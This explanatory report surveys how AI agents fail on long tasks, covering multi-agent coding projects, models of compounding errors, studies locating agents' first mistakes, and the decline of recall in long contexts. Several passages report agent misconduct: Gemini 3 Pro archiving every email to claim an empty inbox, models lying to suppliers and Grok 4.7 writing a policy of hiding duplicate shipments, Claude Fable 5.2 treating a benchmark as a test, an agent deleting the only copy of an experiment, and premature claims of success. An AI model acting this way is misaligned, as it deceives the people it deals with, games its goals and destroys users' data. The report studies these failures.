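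The AI Village, run by the organisation AI Digest, gives agents a wider range of work. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a shared group chat. Over nine months of 2025, the agents pursued sixteen open-ended goals lasting 20 to 80 hours each. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how Gemini 3 Pro, asked to get an inbox down to zero, emptied it by archiving every email without dealing with the messages.

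### A C compiler in two weeks

Software projects have produced more impressive results. In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code. It can build the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

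The agents chose their own tasks and resolved conflicts between their changes. Carlini spent most of his effort on the environment they worked in, finding high-quality test suites, watching for the agents' mistakes, and writing new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting changes that broke working code.

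Carlini also had to intervene when the agents got stuck on compiling the Linux kernel. Sixteen agents can divide the hundreds of separate problems in a test suite among themselves, but the kernel was effectively one problem. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. To separate the work, Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down further. This let different agents work on different bugs. The coordinator of *The House on the Borderland* had no trusted video generator to substitute, which helps explain why it had much more trouble locating faults.

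The finished compiler still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its output was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a working program, were buggy. It couldn't build every project, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with its optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these defects, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that already worked. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026).

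The project consisted of nearly 2,000 sessions, each starting with an empty context window and relying on progress files that agents had left in earlier sessions. Even if all sixteen agents had worked around the clock for the two weeks, the average session would have lasted less than three hours. The files, the tests and Carlini kept the work continuous between sessions, so the project doesn't show that one agent can keep working well for two weeks.

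### A web browser in a week

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used hundreds of agents at once. Its first design let them coordinate as equals through a shared file, which each agent locked while updating. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, until twenty agents did the work of two or three. A version without locks was sturdier, but the agents made small, safe changes and none took responsibility for the difficult tasks.

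The design that worked divided the jobs among planners, workers and a judge. Planners study the code and create tasks, and each worker completes one task without considering the whole project. At the end of each cycle, the judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Using this design, agents running GPT-5.2 spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code.

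The browser partly worked. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, noted that it displayed Google's homepage mostly correctly, apart from badly styled buttons, a huge stray plus sign and a garbled tab name. Fortune (2026) called such systems buggy, incomplete, expensive and not ready for production. Cursor's agents did better on some work inside its existing product. One agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor accepted that code for release. Another project replaced the framework behind Cursor's interface over more than three weeks. The new code passed the automatic tests, but Lin cautioned that people still needed to review it carefully.

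### What newer models changed

Carlini has given the same compiler project to each model in the Claude 4 series, so it is one of the better comparisons of models over time. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Carlini presumably improved the harness as well, so some of the progress may not be due to the models.

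Persistence has also improved, but unevenly. Lin found in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 stayed focused over long periods, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Carlini avoided early stopping by running Claude in an endless loop that started a new session whenever it finished. The judge in Cursor's design serves a similar purpose. Even with GPT-5.2, Cursor needed periodic fresh starts because agents drifted from the goal or fixated on one narrow approach.

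The strongest models seem largely free of the kind of collapse seen in 2025, when a late delivery ended a business, but some of their remaining misconduct is deliberate. In September 2026, Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. It counted a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the figure up. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain why Opus 5.5, after paying one supplier $1.35 per soda, told another thirteen steps later that it was paying $1.00. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

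Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), which cites an Andon Labs post. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. It is unclear whether the suspicion caused these trading mistakes, but a low score from a model that thinks its customers are part of a test isn't good evidence that it loses track of long tasks.

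## How one mistake spreads through a run

Many of the vending businesses that collapsed in 2025 went wrong at a single step, when the agent misread a supplier's email about a delivery. Most of the agent's earlier steps had been fine. A long run may fail simply because it contains more chances to make such a mistake. But each mistake might also make the next one more likely, in which case long runs would fail more often than their length alone would explain.

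### Compounding errors

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps *H* that an agent can complete with probability *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

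An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, their scores would barely differ. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to be slowing while the length of task that models can complete is still growing exponentially.

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using minutes instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would need. The agent's success rate then halves with each fixed increase in task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks and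 6% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

### Why measured failure rates fall

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, wrote that his hypothesis was probably wrong, because a new analysis of METR's data had convinced him that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The analysis used a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter *k* for how the risk changes. If *H* is now the 50% time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

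2^−(*t*/*H*)^*k*

Setting *k* to 1 gives Ord's original model, and a *k* below 1 means the risk falls with time. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, and for humans it was about 0.37.

It is also possible to fit the data about as well without assuming that anything happens minute by minute. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as something like an opponent's rating in chess. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon *H* succeeds with probability *H* / (*H* + *t*), which is METR's own curve with β set to about 0.69. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the three formulas give:

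| | Constant risk | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) | Length as a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on four-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Longest task at 99% reliability | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | 73 seconds |

The falling-risk and rating formulas give nearly the same results for long tasks, but their estimates of the task length an agent can handle with 99% reliability differ by a factor of twelve. Ord compares the Weibull curve with METR's fitted curves and puts the gap at a factor of twenty. He concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons, though much useful work needs that level of reliability.

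A falling failure rate may not mean that agents become more careful as they work. The analysis compared success rates on tasks of different lengths and did not follow agents through individual tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, even if the risk within each task stayed constant. Suppose that half the tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour, and half are easy, with a 5% chance. In the first hour, the agent fails on 27.5% of them. Out of every hundred original tasks, 47.5 easy ones and 25 hard ones remain, so the agent fails on only 20.5% of the remaining tasks in the second hour. In the third hour, it fails on about 15% of those still left.

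METR's data contain roughly this kind of mixture. An agent always succeeds on some tasks near its horizon and always fails on others, as METR found with GPT-5. So the falling rate isn't good evidence that agents recover from their mistakes. The lower *k* for humans is ambiguous for the same reason. People may be better at noticing and repairing errors, but METR also timed many people with varying expertise, and pooling them would lower *k* too.

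Newer models have a lower risk at every length, but *k* and the shape of the curve have hardly changed. If that continues, the 99% horizon should grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon, from a much lower and very uncertain base. METR also expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

### Models that repeat their own errors

Success rates on whole tasks can't show whether mistakes cause more mistakes, so Sinha and colleagues used a simple task in which they scored each step separately. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The sequence of words is the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the plan. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the total it gave on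 the previous turn, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't automatically make all the later turns wrong.

The first models tested came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to make a mistake that likely within 15 turns, which is hard to reconcile with almost perfect accuracy on the first.

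The growing length of the text alone could have caused the decline. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone did some harm. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further. This is self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors once its own earlier errors are in its context. Because the experiment varied the past answers while keeping the length the same, it is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a record of ordinary runs would be.

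Much larger models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when their history was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors, an effect called self-conditioning. This probably happens because training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and another wrong sum is the most plausible continuation of a record full of them.

By contrast, the Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, were as accurate on turn 100 when every past answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may have weakened the tendency to continue the text. They also noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

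A model can do well at adding numbers while ignoring its earlier answers, but an agent can't ignore the current state of a program it has been editing for three hours. Even if it disregards its past reasoning, the bad edit is still in the file and the deleted data are still gone. Nearly all of today's leading agents reason before they act, so the self-conditioning seen in the sums may explain less of their behaviour than it did in early 2025. But a mistake does the same damage to the work whether or not the model reasons.

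Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. Without it, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 was equally likely to err at each addition, it made about one error per 10,000 additions. Agents on real tasks fail after far fewer steps, so mistakes in carrying out a known plan probably cause only a small share of their failures.

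Another remedy, showing the model only its most recent turns, helped a good deal because old errors dropped out of view. This may be one reason agents running simulated startups did best with only 20 or 30 turns of history. Dropping old turns loses nothing in the adding task, because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to check their earlier steps helped less. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but then ran out of context because the checks were so long. The Qwen3 reasoning models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

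Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment. The researchers looked for agents that kept repeating their mistakes, and an agent may do that because it doesn't know how to do the task.

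### What happened after a mistake in 2,518 runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of mistakes in realistic work. It covers 565 software engineering runs, in which agents fixed reported problems in real code; 1,851 "computer use" runs, in which agents typed commands into a terminal; and 102 runs in which agents analyzed biological data. The software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. They used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are no longer the strongest.

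A step counted as wrong only if it met three conditions. The agent had to make a decision that changed something, rather than just read a file. The decision had to be wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, not just in hindsight. It also had to lead the task away from a solution, although a later step could still undo it. Two annotators independently located the first mistake in each run and agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A third annotator settled disagreements. For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also checked the labels that the source datasets provided for every step.

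In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong when the previous step was correct and 40.4% when it was wrong. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These rates come from the human step labels and cover 2,416 of the runs. They exclude the biology runs, which had labels only for the first mistake.

The figures on recovery cover fewer runs. Annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs, and the agent went on to solve the task in 30.5% of them. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning, according to AI models that read the runs. The outcomes of all 2,518 runs were:

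| | Contains a first mistake | No wrong step found |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | about 810 |
| Task failed | about 780 | 588 |

In 588 of the failed runs (43%), the annotators could not identify a step where the run went wrong. The work in these runs seems to have gone wrong gradually, through decisions that were each defensible. So the idea that a single early mistake causes a run to fail applies to little more than half of the failures. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery and detection as directional because the samples are smaller.

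The 30.5% also combines two fields with very different results. Software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks. Terminal agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%. Within each field, the recovery rates of agents that noticed the mistake and agents that didn't differed by at most two percentage points. Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast between the fields to feedback, because software tests can expose errors and confirm repairs. This is plausible, and it fits Carlini's experience with the C compiler, where good tests did much to keep the agents on course. But the tasks in the two fields also differ in difficulty, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of feedback.

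The last step usually doesn't show that a run has failed. Annotators labelled it correct in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs. That figure is somewhat inflated because it includes runs with no wrong steps, which always end on a correct one. Without those runs, I estimate from the published counts that it would be roughly 70%.

A successful result can also hide damage. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and finished its task. An audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions. Most were irreversible, and 54% were in steps that annotators had labelled correct.

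### A two-state model of errors

The step-to-step rates can replace the constant *p* in the simplest model. Let *a* be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and *b* the chance after a wrong one. In a long run, the share of wrong steps, *w*, settles where the two sources of wrong steps add up to *w* itself:

*w* = *a*(1 − *w*) + *bw*, so *w* = *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*)

The share of wrong steps is 0.030 / 0.626, or about 4.8%, for software and 0.053 / 0.472, or about 11.2%, for terminal work. If wrong steps didn't make further wrong steps more likely, the shares would be 3.0% and 5.3%. Errors come in short bursts that average 1 / (1 − *b*) steps, which is 1.7 in software and 2.4 in terminal work.

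The labelled data contain 4.3% and 10.9% wrong steps, close to the calculated shares. This match is weak evidence for the model, because both rates came from the same labels and the equation mostly restates them. The share of runs with no wrong step is a harder test. For a terminal run of average length, 31 steps, the model predicts a 0.947^31 chance of no wrong step, or about 18%, but the annotators found none in 55% of terminal runs. Many runs are shorter than average, which would raise the predicted figure, but probably not nearly to 55%.

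The wrong steps are concentrated in fewer than half of the terminal runs, at an average of seven or eight each. This again reflects the mixture of easy and hard tasks. A wrong step is partly a sign that the agent is on a task it can't do, so earlier errors don't account for the whole jump from 5.3% to 58.1%. If the wrong steps were scattered at random within the runs that contain any, roughly a fifth of the steps after a wrong step would also be wrong. The observed 58.1% is nearly three times that, so errors do seem to lead to further errors, but less than the raw comparison suggests.

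The model leaves out several other important features of real runs. In the model, each step depends only on the one before it, so an agent that deletes a database and then makes one correct move counts as recovered. A mistyped command counts as much as a hopeless strategy. The predicted share of mistakes levels off within a few steps, whereas in the failed runs the number of mistakes kept rising from the first third to the last. The model also doesn't predict whether the task succeeds, which is a serious gap because 588 runs failed without a single wrong step.

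### Which mistakes start a failure

Rahman and colleagues had AI models sort 6,967 mistakes into ten families and judge whether each was new or caused by an earlier one. Two models agreed reasonably well on these broad judgements, but not on the finer categories.

Faulty actions, such as commands that the system rejects or that the agent has already tried, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of these actions did not result from an earlier mistake. For reasoning errors, such as a false assumption about the code, the figure was 69%. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a bug lies in the database. It may then run a dozen commands against tables that don't exist, and each counts as a faulty action. Correcting the commands would not help, because the agent would still be looking for the bug in the database.

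Reasoning and planning errors accounted for 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions accounted for 24% of first mistakes. The most common single mistake was a strategy that could not have solved the task. Faulty actions still accounted for about 1,100 fresh mistakes, more than planning or reasoning did separately, so an agent that never issued an invalid command would avoid many failures.

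As runs went on, more of the mistakes stemmed from earlier ones. New mistakes fell from 58% of the total in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Problems with tools and setup occurred mostly early, while premature claims of success and poor checking appeared mainly near the end.

Memory errors were only 1.2% of the total, but runs of about 30 steps seldom put much strain on a context window. Forgetting may still be a major cause of failure in agents that work for days.

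### How failures change as tasks get longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, collecting more than 3,100 runs. In all four settings, success rates stayed steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply as tasks got longer.

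On the robot-arm tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. If each second-level task had been two of the shortest tasks in a row, and errors were independent, the rate at that level would have been 86%. However, the agents wrote the whole plan in advance and never saw the results of their actions, so the drop reflects poor planning rather than a failure to recover from mistakes. For websites and operating systems, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would make the later decline look steeper than it was.

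Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become the main causes of failure as tasks get longer. Their published figures don't establish this, because they divide failures by setting and model, not by task length. Planning errors were the largest group in every setting, from 37% of failures on operating systems to 95% with robot arms. The share caused by memory limits varied widely by model, at 18% for GPT-5-mini but only 2% for Claude.

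The study also has a category for small mistakes that accumulate, which accounts for 0.1% of failures on operating systems and none elsewhere. The labelling probably explains why the share is so low despite the finding that errors spread. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to one main cause, so they would count a bad plan followed by twenty useless commands once, as a planning error. Rahman and colleagues would have counted the commands as well.

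### A small model that looks for the first mistake

If a failure often starts with one step, finding that step automatically would help. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their labelled runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and tested whether six large models could find the first mistake in each failed run. The best accuracy was 27% on software runs and 32% on terminal runs. The models often came close. For example, GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 22% of the software runs and a step within three of it in 49%.

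The models were better at judging whether a run contained a mistake at all, but each had its own bias. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty software runs, though about two in five of the runs it flagged contained no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of them.

The researchers then used the step labels to train Scout, a small verifier model with 4 billion parameters. Scout first learned from written explanations of why each step was right or wrong, then through reinforcement learning. Most steps are correct, so the reward had to discourage Scout from labelling every step correct. The researchers multiplied the share of correct steps it recognised by the share of wrong steps it caught. Labelling every step correct therefore scores zero, whereas it would score half the maximum if the two shares were averaged.

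Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the large models. It also helped agents that had made several attempts at a task. Scout read all the attempts and picked the one it thought most likely to be correct:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Scout's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The terminal gain is large, but that benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gain means seven or eight more solved. On software tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 77.4% when it made the choice, nearly as well as Scout. Scout had trained on terminal and software runs, so the biology gain, though smaller, is the best sign that its skill carries over to unfamiliar work.

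Choosing among finished runs is also an inefficient way to deal with mistakes. The terminal result required about five complete attempts per task, and a verifier can't help if all five fail. Rahman and colleagues suggest using the verifier during a run instead, so that the agent can back out of a mistake before it spreads. But the verifier's own errors would then compound. If it wrongly flagged 5% of correct steps, it would interrupt about four in five flawless runs of 31 steps.

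## How details drop out of a long context

Memory errors were rare in the short runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, but an agent that works for hours can accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, files, test results and notes. It may then overlook a detail that is still in its context window word for word. This decline is generally called context rot. It has several causes, and newer models handle some of them much better than others.

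### How a model uses its context

Batitskaia (2026) points out in *A model remembers nothing* that a model works only from the text it receives, so a developer can write invented replies into a conversation's history and the model will continue as if it had written them.

To produce each new token, the model relies on a mechanism called attention. It gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it seems at that point, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If token *i* has the score *sᵢ*, its weight is

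*wᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The model then blends information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Large models do this many times in parallel, with different scores each time, and repeat it in layer after layer.

Since the weights add up to one, every extra token takes a little weight from the others. If one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each irrelevant one, it gets 69% of the weight among 10,000 irrelevant tokens but only 6% among 320,000. Training can widen the difference in scores, so a real model can still pick out the token, but it has to separate relevant from irrelevant text more sharply as the context grows.

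### Position in the text

*Lost in the Middle*, published by Liu and colleagues in 2023, made this kind of failure widely known. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it came at the beginning or the end. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving it to the middle could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

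*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) notes that the first few tokens of a text absorb a lot of attention even when they mean little. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) found that training also affects which parts of a text a model favours. Training on tasks that require recall from far back makes it favour the beginning, training on tasks that depend on recent text makes it favour the end, and training on both makes it neglect the middle.

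The pattern can change as the window fills. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that models did worst on information in the middle of texts that filled up to about half the window. In longer texts, models did better the closer the information was to the end. This would be bad for an agent, because its original instructions usually come at the beginning.

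In current models, though, position seems to matter much less. Li and colleagues repeated the 2023 test with 20 documents and 500 questions per language. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by 2.1 points between positions, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V4's varied by 2.7 points in English but 6.2 in Arabic. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the variation further. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models and classified the middle-of-context failure as expired, meaning that no more than a fifth of the original effect remains. Twenty documents are far shorter than a day of agent history, so these results are less reassuring for very long runs.

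### Similar and irrelevant material

Extra text can worsen a model's performance wherever the important detail sits. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that their performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. *CORVUS* (2026) cites a related finding by Du and colleagues that longer input can worsen performance even when the model retrieves the relevant facts perfectly.

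Models also rely on matching words to find details in a long text. A typical "needle" test hides one sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares some of its wording. A test called NoLiMa removes the shared words, so models have to find the sentence by its meaning. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that 11 of the 13 models fell below half their short-text accuracy at 32,000 tokens, although all of them had advertised context windows of at least 128,000. Agents often face this harder task, as when they need to apply the correction "no modern objects" to a scene description that mentions a wristwatch but shares no words with the correction.

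Newer models find single facts far better, but they still miss some in very long texts. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated an imaginary universe of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, with the same few kinds of facts about each, so that every entry resembled thousands of others. Five models answered questions about single entries almost perfectly in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 67% to 87% of questions correctly, depending on the format of the text. In one format, three-quarters of its errors were replies that it had insufficient information, although the text contained the fact. No model made up an answer when the fact was missing.

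An agent's history is full of near-duplicates, such as hundreds of similar log lines. *AgentLongBench* (2026), which builds its texts from agents' interactions with an environment, found that accuracy dropped sharply as those interactions grew longer. Models had particular trouble when the answer was in a dense tool log, even when the total length was the same.

### Outdated versions of the same fact

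A long run also leaves several versions of one fact in the context. An agent might set a program's network port to 8000, change it to 8080 and later to 9000, and the context will still contain all three numbers. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories make newer ones harder to recall.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this by showing models a stream of updates to as many as 46 labels and asking for the latest value of each. The right answer is always the last value given for that label, so the search is easy, but accuracy still fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. Kutomanov notes that tracking more labels caused the same decline even when the text stayed the same length. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two labels to below 5% with 46. Larger models were less affected by interference from old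 values, but models with longer context windows were not. Telling a model to ignore the old values barely helped, according to *Learning to Forget* (2026).

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models, and in all of them old values disrupted the recall of new ones more than the reverse. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty, so this kind of interference is hard to notice. Unlike the models in these experiments, an agent can reopen the configuration file and read the current port, but it first has to suspect that its information is out of date. *AgentLongBench* also found that models struggled to track changing states over many steps, and in November 2026 the research institute Ai2 released *StateBench*, a benchmark for this ability.

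### Finding a fact and applying it

An agent often has to apply a detail without being reminded of it. This is a different skill from passing a retrieval test, where the question identifies what to look for.

Kutomanov describes a 2024 experiment in which three models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns, while requirements for the form of their answers accumulated to a maximum of six. The models met 81% of the requirements on the first turn and 64% on the twentieth. When the researchers repeated all the requirements at the end of the input, compliance rose by an average of 22 percentage points. The requirements had been in the context the whole time, so a large part of the failure was that the models didn't recall them when needed.

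Later models are better at this but have not fully overcome the problem. Queen and Zou classify the failure to follow instructions over several turns as weakened rather than expired. In a 2026 test with 50-turn conversations, which Kutomanov also reviews, compliance fell between the first turn and the last by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several at once.

In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a programmer describes working with agents that ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The agents had a fairly complete specification in a file, but they often didn't read it, or read it and soon stopped following it. They went back to it only when reminded, so the programmer began quoting the relevant part directly.

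### When requirements multiply

Even a short context can contain too many requirements. Eliav asked models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always there, including an exact closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs. The others required or banned particular words, and software checked every rule. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 5 over 160 essays for each number of rules. The last two columns are calculations that treat the rules as independent.

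| Number of rules | Essays that followed every rule | Implied success per rule | Expected share of perfect essays if success per rule had stayed at 99.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% | 88% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | below about 95% | 60% |

Having more rules to break explains only part of the decline. The model also seems to have become less reliable on each rule. That may be partly because a short essay with dozens of required and forbidden words is hard to write. None of the other four models did much better, and the best of them followed all 80 rules in 1.9% of its essays.

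Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to twelve harder constraints at a time, such as avoiding a common letter. With *k* constraints, the average success rate on each was close to 72% × 0.922^(*k* − 1). With eight constraints, models satisfied each one about 41% of the time on average, and all eight 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, satisfied every constraint less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and twelve of the models at three or fewer. Planning the response in advance made no difference. Correcting it afterwards, or taking the best of five attempts, let models handle only one or two more constraints.

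These results help explain why agents rarely finish a long list of corrections. Suppose an agent receives 400 corrections, roughly the number of lines of notes the maker of *The House on the Borderland* wrote after watching a cut, and has a 95% chance of carrying out each one. On average, it will leave 20 undone. If the misses are independent, its chance of completing the whole list is 0.95^400, or about one in 800 million. To have an even chance of completing the list, it would need a 99.83% chance of carrying out each correction.

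The one-in-800-million chance of a complete list assumes that misses are independent. The average of 20 misses doesn't require that assumption, since an agent that ignored the whole list in one run out of 20 and did everything in the rest would also average 95%. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. Over 400 items, even that small a correlation would raise the chance of a complete list to about 9% under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated failures, so the agent would still usually leave something undone.

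A rate of 95% is not especially pessimistic for hundreds of items handled at once. In a 2025 test that Kutomanov reviews, the best of 20 models included only 68% of 500 required words in a report. However, an agent that makes corrections one at a time has an easier job than a model that must follow every rule in a single response, and current models are stronger than those tested.

### Whether larger windows have solved the problem

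The strongest evidence that context rot is ending comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model. In the test OpenAI used, the model has to pick out a particular one of eight very similar items, such as poems on one topic, in a long text. Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on the longest texts, of up to a million tokens, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 73.8%. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the persistent problems with long contexts. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better at keeping to the original request and earlier constraints when a user adds new instructions during a task.

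In the eight-item test, the model still has to find only one thing. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which a model has to use much or all of the text. The text combines many short messages, each with a date and a user ID, and the model answers questions such as which category was the most common, or how the mix of categories changed after a certain date. Each message is easy to classify, but models had trouble identifying the relevant messages and combining the results.

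Sandlund (2026) gave GPT-5.4 both kinds of test in *Trained Agentic Context Management*. The search test was RULER, a collection of mostly retrieval tasks.

| Length of text in tokens | 10,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 95% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| Oolong | 72% | 60% | 56% | 48% |
| Oolong, by guessing | 23% | 18% | 19% | 16% |

So a model can find individual facts equally well at every length and still get worse at using many of them together. But the table probably exaggerates the decline. On Oolong questions with numerical answers, the score shrinks by a quarter for each unit of error. A count that is off by 1% scores 0.75 if the right answer is 100, and almost zero if it is 3,000. Sandlund also used only 30 Oolong questions at each length. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, and the long-context results in Astra's announcement cover only the search test.

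The newest models show a similar gap when they answer questions about medical records. The records in the MLCR benchmark are 25,000 to 64,000 tokens long, a small fraction of a million-token window. In Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1*, an answer is accurate if nothing in it is wrong and complete if nothing important is missing. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, GPT-6.2 Sol has the highest accuracy, at 98.9%, but the highest completeness is only 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the overall ranking, with 43.9% of its answers passing. A model may leave out a detail to keep its answer short, so low completeness doesn't always mean that the model forgot something. The graders are also language models, and Wisedocs found that they often disagreed about difficult questions.

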